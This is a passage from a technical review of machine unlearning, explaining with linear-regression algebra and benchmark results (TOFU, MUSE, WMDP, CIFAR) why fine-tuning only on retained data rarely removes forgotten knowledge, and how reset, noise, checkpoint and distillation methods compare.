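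These RMU runs suggest that preserving a model's handling of ordinary biology also protects much of what WMDP tests. They don't measure the baseline, because RMU's retained-text term preserves activations instead of training the model to predict text. Retain-only fine-tuning on the same papers would have no forgetting term to counteract that protection. It would probably remove even less of this knowledge than fine-tuning on Wikitext, and might improve the WMDP score.

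### Why a small fall in accuracy is hard to read

A two-point drop in Zephyr's biology score after running the baseline could be partly noise. With 1,273 questions, the margin of error on a single score near 65% is about 2.6 points either way. Scores also vary between test set-ups. Li and colleagues, Dang and colleagues, and Doshi and Stickland report biology scores of 65.5%, 63.7% and 66.3% for the same unmodified Zephyr. A before-and-after comparison is therefore useful only if both scores come from the same set-up.

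A real drop in the WMDP score might still not reflect lost biology knowledge, because training on plain articles can make a chat model worse at answering multiple-choice questions on any subject. Doshi and Stickland's unlearned models show an extreme form of this problem. After gradient ascent, Zephyr answered only 18.5% of the WMDP biology questions correctly, which is below chance. When it did give an answer, though, it was right 68.9% of the time, slightly more often than the original model. These figures imply that it answered only about 27% of the questions. Those may have been the easier ones, but a model that had lost the knowledge would not do so well on them.

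The usual scoring method always selects one of the four letters, so no answers are missing. The score can still understate what a model knows, because a model that has come to favour the letter A regardless of the question will score about 25%.

MMLU has the same format as WMDP, so damage to the model's general ability, or to its handling of multiple-choice questions, should lower both scores, while forgetting hazardous biology should lower mainly WMDP. Because the two scores start at different levels, the fairest comparison is the proportion of each score above 25% that the model has lost. Li and colleagues' results for Zephyr show how much the pattern of losses can vary between methods. In the table, LLMU is Yao and colleagues' gradient ascent method, and SSD and SCRUB are two other published methods.

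| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU | Biology lost, above chance | MMLU lost, above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.5% | 58.5% | – | – |
| LLMU | 59.5% | 45.2% | 15% | 40% |
| SSD | 55.2% | 41.5% | 25% | 51% |
| SCRUB | 45.2% | 53.7% | 50% | 14% |
| CUT | 29.3% | 57.0% | 89% | 4% |

LLMU's score fell six points in biology but much more in general knowledge, so damage to the whole model explains the biology drop better than selective forgetting does. The same comparison would work for retain-only fine-tuning. If the biology score fell from 65.5% to 62.5% and the MMLU score from 58.5% to 56%, both would have lost about 7% of their margin above chance, and there would be no sign that the model had forgotten biology in particular.

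A stable MMLU average can hide large losses in a few of the test's 57 subjects. Li and colleagues' method barely changed the average but greatly reduced scores in virology and computer security. Some of that loss may be appropriate, because, as Thaker and colleagues point out, successful unlearning should also lower scores on retain-test questions that depend on the removed knowledge. For the baseline, the most informative comparison would be between WMDP biology and college biology, which is close to the topic but mostly harmless. If the WMDP biology score fell and the college biology score did not, that would be the first real sign that training on retained text had removed hazardous knowledge.

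## Why training on retained data leaves the target in place

Researchers have published few direct scores for retain-only fine-tuning on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, so the reasons to expect little from it on these benchmarks are partly theoretical. Simple algebra shows that the method has no effect in linear regression. It does change real networks, but the same algebra helps explain why the change is usually small and when it might be large.

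### The update rule

Training lowers the loss by repeatedly moving the weights a short distance against the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. For a model that predicts a number, with squared error as the loss, one update of retain-only fine-tuning is

```
w  ←  w − η · average over retained examples of [ 2 · (prediction − label) · g ]
```

Here η is the learning rate, and g lists how strongly the prediction on that example depends on each weight. In linear regression, g is the example's input.

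This formula does not include the forget set. Each retained example contributes to the update in proportion to the model's error on it, and the target model has almost no error on examples it has already learned. A classifier's update has the same form, except that the error is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer.

In *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*, Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025) prove that if a model fits every training example exactly, a single step from the original weights that combines descent on the retain set, ascent on the forget set and random noise only adds noise to the weights. This is because both gradients are zero.

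The theorem also covers gradient ascent, but gradient ascent still changes real models because their errors are small rather than zero, and ascent amplifies them. Retain-only fine-tuning has nothing that amplifies a small error. Suppose the error on an example is 0.01. If each descent step shrinks it by 10%, it soon becomes negligible, but if each ascent step increases it by 10%, it passes 1 after 49 steps. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) use this kind of exponential growth to prove that gradient ascent pushes apart two linear models that learned the same data in different orders.

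### The linear result, step by step

Ding and colleagues derive the weights that retain-only fine-tuning produces in linear regression with more weights than training examples. They assume that the labels contain no noise, so some set of weights w* fits all of them. The target model has weights w_o, and fine-tuning changes them to w_t. P_t is the projection onto the span of the retained inputs. Multiplying a vector by P_t keeps the part that is a linear combination of those inputs, and multiplying by I − P_t keeps the rest.

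```
1. Every update is a sum of multiples of the retained inputs, so the part of
   the weights outside their span never changes:
        (I − P_t) w_t  =  (I − P_t) w_o

2. At the end, the model fits the retained labels, which settles the part
   inside the span:
        P_t w_t  =  P_t w*

3. Adding the two parts gives
        w_t  =  (I − P_t) w_o  +  P_t w*

4. The target model already fits the retained labels, so P_t w* = P_t w_o, and
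        w_t  =  (I − P_t) w_o  +  P_t w_o  =  w_o
```

The fine-tuned model is therefore the same as the target model, and its loss on the forget set is still zero. Step 3 also gives the weights closest to w_o that fit the retained data, because moving outside the span would add distance without improving the fit.

Ding and colleagues prove that training on retained data leaves the target in place, both when the forget and retain sets have no features in common and when they share some. Even with shared features, the training doesn't disturb what the model knows about the forget set. The retained labels haven't changed, so the weights on the shared features are already right and don't move.

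When the retained and forgotten data overlap, the retrained reference can learn much of what it needs for the forgotten examples from the retained data. This overlap is nearly complete when the forget set is chosen at random. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) prove in *Ascent Fails to Forget* that the reference should be about as accurate on such a forget set as on test data. By their formula, the chance that the two accuracies differ by five percentage points or more is at most 1.4% with 1,000 forgotten examples.

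Ding and colleagues also ran a simulation with 40 examples, 30 of them retained, and fine-tuned on from one to 29 of those 30. The forget-set loss stayed at zero throughout, with and without shared features. Since they generated the data from the same linear model that the proof assumes, the simulation checks the algebra but isn't evidence about neural networks.

### An example with two weights

Suppose the retain set has one example, with input (1, 0) and label 1, and the forget set has one example, with input (1, 1) and label 3. The model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds the results. Fitting the retain example requires the first weight to be 1, and fitting both examples also requires the second weight to be 2.

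| Model | Weights | Prediction on the forgotten example | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | (1, 2) | 3 | 0 |
| Retain-only fine-tuning | (1, 2) | 3 | 0 |
| Retrained reference, starting from (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 4 |

Fine-tuning has no error to correct on the retained example, so it leaves the weights at (1, 2). Retraining starts the second weight at zero and never changes it, because the retained input has a zero in that position. Both models fit the retained example exactly, so no test on retained data could distinguish them.

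Changing the retained label from 1 to 1.5 gives the model something new to learn. Fine-tuning raises the first weight to 1.5 and leaves the second at 2. The prediction on the forgotten example becomes 3.5, for a squared error of 0.25. This prediction changes only because the two examples share the first feature.

Even this small amount of forgetting is misleading. A model retrained on the new label would have weights (1.5, 0), predict 1.5 and have a squared error of 2.25. By the usual ratio, fine-tuning closed 0.25/2.25, or 11%, of the gap. But the fine-tuned model's prediction is still 2 above the retrained model's, as it was before the label changed. The new label shifted both predictions by the same amount, and they still differ because of the second weight, which training on the retained data can't change.

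This holds for any linear model of this kind. Block and colleagues prove that the retrained reference's weights are the projection of the target model's weights onto the span of the retained inputs, if each model has the smallest weights that fit its training data. In the example, projecting (1, 2) onto the direction (1, 0) gives (1, 0). Retraining therefore removes the part of the target's weights outside that span, which fine-tuning on retained data does not change.

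Low loss on the retain set is a poor definition of successful unlearning because the target model already has the lowest possible loss there. Block and colleagues therefore define the goal as the simplest model that fits the retain set, where "simplest" can mean the one with the smallest weights. For linear regression this is a natural choice, since gradient descent from zero finds that solution by itself. For deep networks it is more of a convention, because *Loss is Not Behavior* (2026) and others note that many weight settings can minimise the loss, and it is less clear which one training will find.

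### When there is only one best solution

Retain-only fine-tuning works well for some models. If the regression has a second retained example, with input (0, 1) and label 0, two weights can no longer fit all three labels, and the best compromise is about (1.67, 0.67). The target model then predicts 1.67 and 0.67 on the retained examples, where the labels are 1 and 0. Those errors exist only because of the forgotten example, and training on the retained examples alone corrects them. At a learning rate of 0.1, each step removes a tenth of the remaining error, so about seven steps halve it. The weights converge to (1, 0), the same solution retraining finds.

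The loss on the retained examples is now strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards in every direction by at least some fixed amount. It therefore has a single minimum, which gradient descent reaches from any starting point. *Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) uses this fact to delete data. Its method continues gradient descent from the old weights on the remaining data, which provably brings the model close to the new optimum, then adds noise to hide the small remaining difference. For convex models, its algorithms can handle any number of successive deletions without the error or the time per deletion growing.

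The two regressions differ in whether fitting the forgotten example made the model worse on the retained ones. If it did, fine-tuning on the retained data can correct the resulting errors. A model with enough weights to fit every example has no such errors, so fine-tuning has nothing to correct.

Fraboni, Van Waerebeke and colleagues (2024), in *SIFU*, a study of how to remove one participant's data from a jointly trained model, give a formula for what happens in the second situation. Take two models with different starting weights and train both on the same retained data for N steps, as fine-tuning and retraining do. For linear regression, with X as the table of retained inputs, their difference at the end is

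```
final difference  =  (I − η XᵀX)^N  ·  starting difference
```

With one retained input of (1, 0) and a learning rate of 0.1, the matrix multiplies any difference in the first weight by 0.9^N after N steps and any difference in the second weight by 1. After 100 steps, 0.003% of the first difference and all of the second remain. When there are more features than examples, at least one direction has a multiplier of 1, so Fraboni and colleagues conclude that no amount of fine-tuning can produce the retrained model.

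They also list how much a single step can change the distance between two models, provided the learning rate is small enough. Here β is an upper limit on how sharply the loss curves and μ is a lower limit:

| Shape of the loss | One step multiplies the distance by at most |
|---|---|
| Strongly convex | 1 − ηβμ/(β + μ), which is below 1 |
| Convex | 1 |
| Not convex | 1 + ηβ, which is above 1 |

The middle row covers linear regression with spare weights, where the distance between the models can't grow but need not shrink. The last row covers neural networks. These are only upper limits on the distance, so two networks might still converge in practice, but this isn't guaranteed.

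Adding a forgetting term doesn't automatically deal with the directions that the retained data leave unconstrained. In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) analyse a method that trains on random labels for the forget set and correct labels for the retain set. In their logistic regression, the resulting model agrees with the retrained one on every retained example but can disagree on other inputs that resemble the forgotten ones. They write that fine-tuning on retained data "does not remove the forget directions". Their result is about the combined method, but the same reason applies to the plain baseline, because fitting the retained data determines the model's behaviour on those data without determining it on other inputs.

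### Weight decay is too slow to help

Weight decay, a common part of training, shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each update, so even a weight that the data don't affect drifts towards zero. In the two-weight example, it would eventually turn (1, 2) into nearly (1, 0), which is the reference. Whether this matters in practice depends on how long it takes.

With learning rate η and decay λ, each update multiplies an untouched weight by 1 − ηλ. At a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay of 0.01, which are ordinary values for fine-tuning a language model, the calculation is

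```
shrinkage per update  =  0.00001 × 0.01  =  0.0000001     (one part in ten million)
updates to halve      =  ln 2 / 0.0000001  ≈  6.9 million
```

Over the 625 updates of the original TOFU fine-tuning, an untouched weight would lose about 0.006% of its value.

Weight decay shrinks weights faster under other settings. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay of 0.0005, ordinary values for an image classifier, an untouched weight halves in about 139,000 updates. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, which are more typical of language model pretraining, halving takes about 23,000 updates. Decay could therefore matter in a long training run with pretraining settings, though it is irrelevant to a short fine-tuning run.

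But weight decay also pulls the weights toward zero, while for TOFU and MUSE they should return to the values of the existing language model from which the retrained references start. Decay strong enough to erase an invented author would also erode everything else that the retained examples don't use, which is most of a language model's knowledge.

### What changes in a real network

Neural networks break the assumptions of the linear proof in several ways. They are not linear, their loss is never exactly zero, and nearly everything they learn shares weights with everything else. For a small update, one formula covers all of these:

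```
change in forget-set loss  ≈  − η · (retain-set gradient · forget-set gradient)
```

If the gradients of the retain and forget losses point in similar directions, their dot product is positive, and training on the retain set also improves the model on the forget set. This training causes forgetting only if the gradients point in opposing directions, which makes the dot product negative.

Suppose the target model's training ran until it reached a minimum of the full loss, with some error left over. At a minimum, the gradients from the two sets cancel. With n_r retained and n_f forgotten examples,

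```
n_r · (retain-set gradient)  +  n_f · (forget-set gradient)  =  0
retain-set gradient  =  − (n_f / n_r) · forget-set gradient
```

The retain-set and forget-set gradients point in opposite directions, so the first step of retain-only fine-tuning causes some forgetting, as it did in the regression with three examples. But the effect is weak when the forget set is small. On TOFU's 1% split, n_f/n_r is 1/99, so the retain-set gradient would be 1/99 the size of the forget-set gradient. The forget-set gradient is itself small because the model knows the answers in the forget set well.

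Many networks stop training before they reach a minimum, and then the two gradients can point the same way. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) measured the similarity between these gradients in two image networks, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. It compared the networks before and after "grokking", a jump in performance on new data long after a network has learned its training examples.

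| Network | Before grokking | After grokking |
|---|---|---|
| Simple convolutional network | 0.990 | 0.521 |
| ResNet | 0.999 | 0.426 |

All four values are positive. By the formula above, a small step that lowers these networks' loss on retained examples would also lower their loss on forgotten examples. Before grokking, the two kinds of example would have almost the same effect on the weights. Real networks share features far more than Ding and colleagues' simplest case allows, but here the sharing would help preserve what the networks learned from the forget set. Training on the fan wiki in MUSE could preserve knowledge of the Harry Potter novels in the same way. These are only two networks, though, and the similarity might be much lower in a large language model with unrelated forget and retain sets.

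The formula may also explain why fine-tuning closed a larger share of the gap for whole classes than for random images in Ding and colleagues' CIFAR experiments. A classifier's usual loss reaches zero only if the model becomes infinitely confident, so a small gradient always remains. When a whole class is missing, every retained image belongs to another class, and each update makes the missing class slightly less likely on all of them. Some of that change will carry over to the forgotten images. When random images are removed, the retained data still includes every class, so the updates don't lower any one class's probability across all retained images.

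### Small networks that did move

Block and colleagues tested retain-only fine-tuning on networks small enough to inspect. In one test, a network had learned points on a sine curve and some bad points, which all had the value 1.5. The aim was to make the network forget the bad points and return to the curve. The score is the largest distance between the network's output and the sine curve, so lower is better. Each reported score is the median of 20 trials.

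| Epochs | Retain-only fine-tuning | With a penalty on large weights | Gradient ascent | Block and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.38 | 3.38 | 3.56 | 1.89 |
| 100 | 1.85 | 1.67 | 27.7 | 1.07 |
| 1,000 | 1.58 | 1.29 | 1,700 | 0.84 |

Block and colleagues conclude that methods based mainly on descent have difficulty moving away from the original solution. That is fair as a comparison with their own method, but retain-only fine-tuning still cut the distance by more than half between 10 and 1,000 epochs. Under the linear theorem, the model would not move. The penalty, which acts much like weight decay, made no difference after ten epochs and only a modest one after 1,000, when the results with and without it still overlapped across trials.

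Another test used coloured images of the digits 0 and 1. In the retain set, each digit always had its own colour, while the forget set contained digits in the wrong colour. A network trained only on the retain set would learn to classify digits by colour, which is easier to recognise than shape, but the target model had to use shape because colour was unreliable in its training data. Block and colleagues measured how often each unlearned network's answer matched the colour.

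Several methods scored 0.50, which is presumably where the target model started. Retain-only fine-tuning on 1% of the retain set scored 0.60 after five epochs and 0.76 after ten. If the target started at 0.50 and the reference would score 1, ten epochs closed about half of the gap. With 10% of the retain set, the score stayed near 0.73. These are medians of only five trials, and individual runs tended either to switch to colour or to stay with shape.

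This is an exception to the idea that fine-tuning on retained data won't change a model that already fits them. The target model classified those digits perfectly, yet fine-tuning often changed how it did so. One likely reason is that a network with the right answers can still lower its loss by becoming more confident, and colour gave it an easy way to do that. In most unlearning benchmarks, the retained data offer no such shortcut. For example, a language model can't become more confident about the retained TOFU authors by losing what it knows about the ones it is meant to forget.

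Networks can also get stuck because their loss, unlike that of linear models, can have several separate valleys. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues constructed a classifier with two weights and 14 data points, then tried to make it forget two of the points. Descent on the retain set combined with ascent on the forget set moved the model into a valley where it misclassified two of the 12 retained points, compared with one after retraining. Later fine-tuning on the retain set couldn't get it out. The original model was already in the same valley as the retrained one, so retain-only fine-tuning should have reached the retrained solution. But whether a model starts in the right valley is partly luck, and with a larger forget set it may not.

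### How this fits with catastrophic forgetting

Training on retained data leaves old knowledge in place, while catastrophic forgetting destroys it, because the two occur under different conditions. Large errors on new data produce large weight changes, which destroy old knowledge when the new data need different values for the same weights. Ding and colleagues mention only in passing that catastrophic forgetting may contradict their result.

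In McCloskey and Cohen's addition experiment, the network forgot the old problems because it made large errors on the new ones, and correcting those errors changed the weights that held the old answers. Retain-only fine-tuning usually meets neither condition, because the target model learned the retained examples together with the forget set and its weights already fit both.

The two-weight model can show catastrophic forgetting too. Suppose it starts with weights (1, 2) and is trained on a new example with input (0, 1) and label 0. It initially predicts 2, and correcting that error lowers the second weight from 2 to 0. The prediction on the forgotten example then drops from 3 to 1, which matches the reference's answer. But this example could not have been in the original retain set, because a model that fits all its training data would already have predicted 0.

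The earlier language-model results fit this account. Gu and colleagues trained for an extra epoch on familiar medical notes and emails, which removed none of the memorised texts. When Rezaei and colleagues trained a model on web pages, its knowledge of both the forgotten and the retained TOFU authors weakened. The comparison isn't clean because the models, learning rates and amount of training also differed. A better test would fine-tune copies of one model for the same number of steps, some on familiar text and some on new text.

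Fraboni and colleagues provide supporting evidence from image networks. They divided the training data among 100 participants, removed some of the participants, and gave each unlearning method between 25% and 50% of the original training time. They report that fine-tuning on the remaining participants' data caused too little forgetting on the four datasets where they used neural networks. Since this was far more training than TOFU's rules would allow, short training runs can't be the only reason the method performs poorly.

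The face-recognition contest is harder to reconcile with the theory, because a single epoch of fine-tuning may have closed about 40% of the gap in average accuracy. The target model had not fitted its training photographs perfectly, so some gradient remained, but the theory doesn't predict how much forgetting that should cause. The theory fits better with the results of the contest's stricter test, in which some individual photographs remained easy to detect.

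For large language models, the best evidence that the starting point matters comes from Yu and colleagues. They fine-tuned models with 1 billion to 14 billion weights on the same four datasets in different orders, then applied identical unlearning to the dataset that had trained them to refuse unsafe requests. After gradient ascent on an 8-billion-weight Llama model, the average log-probability of those refusals fell by 14.9 when the model had learned them first, but by only 2.9 when it had learned them last. Retain-only fine-tuning might be less sensitive to that order, since Yu and colleagues' proof and experiments cover only methods that train on the forget set alone.

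## Adding an erasing step, and what retained data can restore

Retain-only fine-tuning starts from weights that already fit the retain set, so it tends to change them little. Several researchers have changed the weights first and then trained on retained data. This usually removes much more of what the model learned from the forget set, but it lowers accuracy, takes more computing time or requires access to the forget set.

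### Resetting the last layers

Goel and colleagues ran the simplest comparison, between two methods called CF-k and EU-k. CF-k fine-tunes the last k layers of a network on the retain set and freezes the others. EU-k ("exact-unlearning the last k layers") does the same but first resets those k layers to random values. In one test, a small image classifier had to forget a whole class from a five-class version of CIFAR-10.

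| Model | Forgotten images still assigned to their old class | Share of the gap closed | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 98.0% | 0% | – |
| CF-1 | 18.3% | 81% | 4.43 |
| EU-1 | 9.6% | 90% | 9.38 |
| CF-10 | 15.6% | 84% | 5.22 |
| EU-10 | 2.0% | 98% | 10.78 |
| Retrained reference | 0.0% | 100% | 12.33 |

EU-10, which resets ten layers, removed most of what CF-10 had left behind, but it took 87% as long as retraining the whole network, so there is little reason to use it.

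CF-10 did surprisingly well for a method with no reset. In Ding and colleagues' whole-class test, ordinary fine-tuning closed at most 8% of the gap. One difference is that CF-10 ran for 42% of the retraining time, compared with 3% in Ding's test. It reused the original training procedure, so its learning rate was probably high too. Forgetting a whole class is also an easy test to pass, because the last layer only has to stop predicting that class. Goel and colleagues found that this test could not detect anything left in the earlier layers.

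They therefore designed a harder test. They swapped the labels of some cat and dog photographs, trained a 110-layer network on the altered data, and used the mislabelled photographs as the forget set. After unlearning, the network should stop confusing cats with dogs. Resetting and retraining only the last layer left much of the confusion in place, so the frozen layers must have held part of it.

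For the same number of layers, CF-k removed nearly as much confusion as EU-k in half the time, so a reset is not always necessary. This forget set is unusual, though, because the retained photographs of cats, all correctly labelled, contradict the forgotten ones labelled as dogs. In TOFU, the data about the retained authors doesn't contradict anything about the forgotten ones.

### Damaging a network and repairing it

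In the competition to make a model forget faces, where plain fine-tuning had the lowest forgetting score, most entries had what Triantafillou and colleagues call an "erase" phase and a "repair" phase. Six of the seven leading entries they analysed damaged the weights directly. Some reset whole layers, others reset individual weights according to their size or gradient, and two added random noise. The seventh, Fanchuan, trained on the forget set instead. It first pushed the model towards giving every age group the same probability, then used a loss that contrasts the model's predictions on forgotten and retained photographs.

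Most entries repaired the damaged model with ordinary training on the retain set. A few instead trained it to imitate the original model's predictions on retained photographs.

The entry with the best forgetting score, Sebastian, pruned 99% of the weights before repairing the network. It also lost the most when the organisers adjusted the scores for accuracy:

```
final score  =  forgetting score  ×  retain accuracy (unlearned / retrained)
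                                  ×  test accuracy (unlearned / retrained)
```

A model with 95% of the reference's accuracy on both sets would lose about 10% of its forgetting score.

This kind of damage also needs tuning. The organisers tried the entries on a second dataset, of handwritten characters, without changing their settings. The Sebastian entry did best by far, but some of the other leading entries did no better than older methods. A developer without a retrained reference model would have trouble telling whether the settings were right.

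### Choosing which weights to change

If only some weights hold what the model learned from the forget set, changing just those should do less harm than pruning almost everything. Ding and colleagues prove a version of this for linear regression. Before fine-tuning, they set to zero the weights for features that appear only in the forgotten data, and the result matches or nearly matches the retrained model. In the earlier example with two weights, setting the second to zero turns the target model's (1, 2) into (1, 0), the same weights as the retrained reference.

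Ding and colleagues show that it is better to keep the weights of features that appear in both the forget set and the retain set. Zeroing these weights makes the model worse on the retain set, unless the fine-tuning uses enough retained data to learn them again.

In a real network, hardly any weight matters only for the forget set. Ding and colleagues therefore measure how strongly the loss on retained data depends on each weight, freeze the weights it depends on most, and let the others change. When the forget set was a whole CIFAR-10 class, the model's error on that class was 99.98% with this method, compared with 8.36% with plain fine-tuning and 100% for the reference.

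The mask may not be the cause of this result, because while it is in place, the method also trains the model to give random wrong labels to the forgotten images. The method is therefore no longer retain-only fine-tuning. SalUn, an older method that uses the same random labels but picks its weights from the forget set, reached 99.78%. Ding and colleagues do not report a run that uses their mask without the random labels. On CIFAR-100, their method also did worse than retraining when the forget set was a random selection of images, with a test accuracy of 69.16% compared with 74.57%.

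Newatia, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, describe a method for organisations that have already deleted the data. Their algorithm, RELOAD, needs one stored item from the original training, the gradient of the loss on all the data at the end. The loss is a sum over examples, so subtraction recovers the part that belongs to the forget set:

```
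1. forget-set gradient  =  stored gradient on all data − gradient on the retain set
2. take one step of gradient ascent along the forget-set gradient
3. for each weight, divide the size of its forget-set gradient
   by the size of its gradient on all data
4. reset the weights with the lowest ratios
5. fine-tune on the retain set until the loss stops falling
```

A low ratio in step 3 is meant to identify weights that already suit the forgotten examples especially well, since small changes to them would barely alter the loss on those examples.

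Newatia and colleagues tested RELOAD on CIFAR-100 with a random 10% of the training images as the forget set. Its accuracy on those images differed from the reference's by 0.30 percentage points, compared with 18.01 for CF-k and 18.77 for gradient ascent. When the forget set was 100 images from a single class, the difference was 3.44 points for RELOAD and 21.84 for CF-k. CF-k had nearly matched a reset on mislabelled cats and dogs, but it did poorly here, where the retained images don't contradict the forgotten ones.

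RELOAD requires the developer to save a gradient before anyone asks for a deletion. The gradient has one number for every weight, so it takes up as much space as the model. The language-model version replaces the gradient with questions about the subject to be forgotten, so the developer must at least keep a record of that subject. On TOFU's 1% split, this version reached a forget quality of 0.40, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. On the 5% and 10% splits, it made the model forget the authors but did not restore the model's other abilities. Newatia and colleagues suspect that the repair set, which had at most 195 examples, was too small.

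### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

A developer who has saved a checkpoint from before the model trained on the forget set could return to it and train it again without that data. TOFU and MUSE make their retrained references this way. The drawback is that the developer has to repeat all the training that came after the checkpoint.

Rezaei and colleagues use the checkpoint without repeating the later training. They fine-tune it on the forget set, record how the weights change, and subtract that change from the target model:

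```
forget vector    =  checkpoint after training on the forget set − checkpoint
unlearned model  =  target model − α · forget vector + β · retain vector
```

The retain vector comes from training on retained data, and α and β set the size of each correction. Here the subtraction causes the forgetting, and the method can't run without the forget set.

They tested OLMo-2-7B on TOFU's 10% split, using checkpoints from several stages of its pretraining. GPT-4o again matched each answer to the closest of several candidates.

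| Model | Forgotten authors: closest to the true answer | Share of the gap closed | Retained authors: closest to the true or reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 81% | 0% | 94% |
| Checkpoint just before TOFU | 16% | 81% | 82% |
| Checkpoint after 3,859 billion tokens | 18% | 79% | 83% |
| Checkpoint after 500 billion tokens | 22% | 74% | 64% |
| Retrained reference | 1% | 100% | 100% |

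The oldest checkpoint, from about 3.5 trillion tokens before TOFU, still led to a lot of forgetting, but the model lost much more of what it knew about the retained authors. A developer therefore doesn't need a checkpoint from just before the forget data, though a recent one preserves more knowledge of the retained authors.

Another of their tests shows why the checkpoint should come from before the model trained on the forget set. They applied the method to the small Llama model that had trained on the TOFU authors and then on ordinary web pages. Forget quality was 0.70 with a checkpoint from before the TOFU training, but about 10⁻⁹ with one saved between the TOFU training and the web pages. Even in the better run, only 45% of the model's answers about forgotten authors were closest to the reference's, so it still didn't behave much like a model that had never trained on them.

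### Noise that comes with a guarantee

None of these methods comes with a proof that a real network has forgotten anything. Random noise can provide one if the developer knows how far the model's weights could be from those of a retrained model. Suppose the distance is at most Δ, and the same amount of noise goes into every weight of both models. By a standard result from differential privacy, the two satisfy the formal definition of unlearning if the standard deviation of the noise is

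```
σ  =  Δ · √( 2 · ln(1.25 / δ) ) / ε
```

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, σ is about 4.8 times Δ. The noise hides the difference between the two models. Later training on the retain set can then restore accuracy without weakening the guarantee, provided that both models go through the same training.

*Descent-to-Delete* can use this idea because Δ is small for its convex models. Neural networks usually have no useful limit on Δ. A developer can create one by first shrinking the weights to a fixed maximum length C, since two such sets of weights are at most 2C apart. But adding enough noise to cover that distance in one step would overwhelm the weights, and repairing the network would amount to training it again.

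Much smaller amounts of noise can help in practice. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) add noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight of an image classifier, then fine-tune it on the retain set. They don't claim a guarantee. By the formula, at the same ε and δ, this much noise would give one only for two models whose weights were at most 0.004 apart in total. By comparison, the noise moves the roughly 11 million weights of their ResNet-18 a total distance of about 66.

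### Training a fresh or damaged copy

Distillation trains one model (the student) to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher). Lee, Foote and colleagues began by using it to test whether a model that behaves like the reference has really forgotten.

They used language models with 100 million weights. One was trained on English and Korean text, with Korean as the knowledge to be forgotten, and a reference model was trained on English only. They then trained two students to imitate the reference, one starting from the bilingual model and the other from random weights, until both gave almost the same outputs as the reference. When all three were later trained on Korean, the student that started from the bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two, which learned at about the same speed. The two students therefore retained different knowledge in their weights despite their nearly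 identical outputs, because they had different starting points.

In practice there is no reference to imitate, so Lee, Foote and colleagues use an unlearned model as the teacher. Training a new student from random weights is expensive, and they offer a cheaper version that starts from a damaged copy of the teacher:

```
student's starting weights  =  (1 − α) · teacher's weights  +  α · β · random noise
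```

When α is 0, the student is an exact copy of the teacher. A larger α makes the forgetting harder to reverse, but the student needs more training to recover its other abilities. For Korean, an α of 0.2 already helped, while multiplication and division needed at least 0.55. The amount of noise, β, mattered much less than α, so most of the benefit came from shrinking the old weights.

At its strongest setting, this method made forgetting as hard to reverse as training from scratch on perfectly filtered data does, with 60–80% of the compute. That is still far more compute than any short fine-tuning run uses. In a test on WMDP with Gemma-2-2B, the student trained on an amount of data equal to only 0.015% of the original pretraining corpus. The hazardous knowledge became harder to recover, but the MMLU score fell by 4.88%, and some other methods reached a similar balance between forgetting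 and general ability.

The student in these experiments can learn from the teacher on unfiltered text, including Korean, because the teacher's predictions on Korean contain very little information about the language.

### When retained data bring the knowledge back

Training on retained data can also undo forgetting. Siddiqui and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and made it forget 500 unusual photographs of aeroplanes. They chose unusual ones because a model retrained without typical photographs still recognises almost all of them, which leaves no gap to measure. The retrained reference model classified slightly less than half of the unusual ones correctly.

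Several unlearning methods lowered the target model's accuracy on the forgotten photographs to about the same level. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned the unlearned models on the retain set, which contains none of those photographs. For some methods, accuracy on the forgotten photographs rose from around 50% to nearly 100%. The reference model's accuracy did not change after the same fine-tuning.

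If the retained photographs had been enough for the models to learn to recognise unusual aeroplanes, the reference model would have improved too. It didn't, so the information must already have been in the unlearned models' weights. Matching the reference model's accuracy had shown only that they weren't using it.

This recovery can occur even though training on retained data leaves a target model almost unchanged. Unlearning often damages performance on retained examples that the target model fitted, and correcting those new errors can move the weights back towards the solution that fitted everything. Siddiqui and colleagues found that recovery was somewhat weaker when they replaced the retained photographs with test images, which fits this explanation because the target model had never trained on the test images.

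Language models show similar recoveries. In the MUSE-News test mentioned earlier, unlearning had apparently closed 149% of the gap in verbatim memory, but the figure fell to 3% after fine-tuning on unrelated puzzles. A model can't learn the wording of BBC articles from puzzles, so the articles were still in the weights, and unlearning had only suppressed the model's tendency to reproduce them.

A low score on the forget set can mean that a model has lost some knowledge or that it still has it but no longer outputs it. Further training on data that don't contain the knowledge helps tell these apart, as long as the reference model is given the same further training. If the unlearned model then improves on the forget set and the reference doesn't, the knowledge was suppressed. If neither improves, the case for removal is stronger, although another kind of training might still bring the knowledge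 back.

Siddiqui and colleagues found that, among properties of the weights, the distance between the unlearned model's weights and the target's best predicted which models recover. The methods that allowed near-complete recovery had moved the weights only a little. Adding noise, or rewarding the model for moving away from its old weights, moved the weights furthest and gave the strongest protection, but also produced the lowest test accuracy.

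The distance between models' weights is evidence about removal but doesn't prove it. Goel and colleagues prove that two simple networks can have almost the same weights and the same test error, yet differ greatly in how easily an attacker can fool them. Weights can also move a long way in directions unrelated to the forget set.

### Which step does the forgetting

Most of these methods change several things at once, so it is hard to tell which step causes the forgetting. The few comparisons that separate the steps mostly point to the one that moves the weights away from the target model's solution. Siddiqui and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the retain set without any penalty on the weights failed to remove the forget set. When they added noise first, the same kind of fine-tuning restored the accuracy that the noise had destroyed, and the resulting model had forgotten the forget set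 and resisted recovery.

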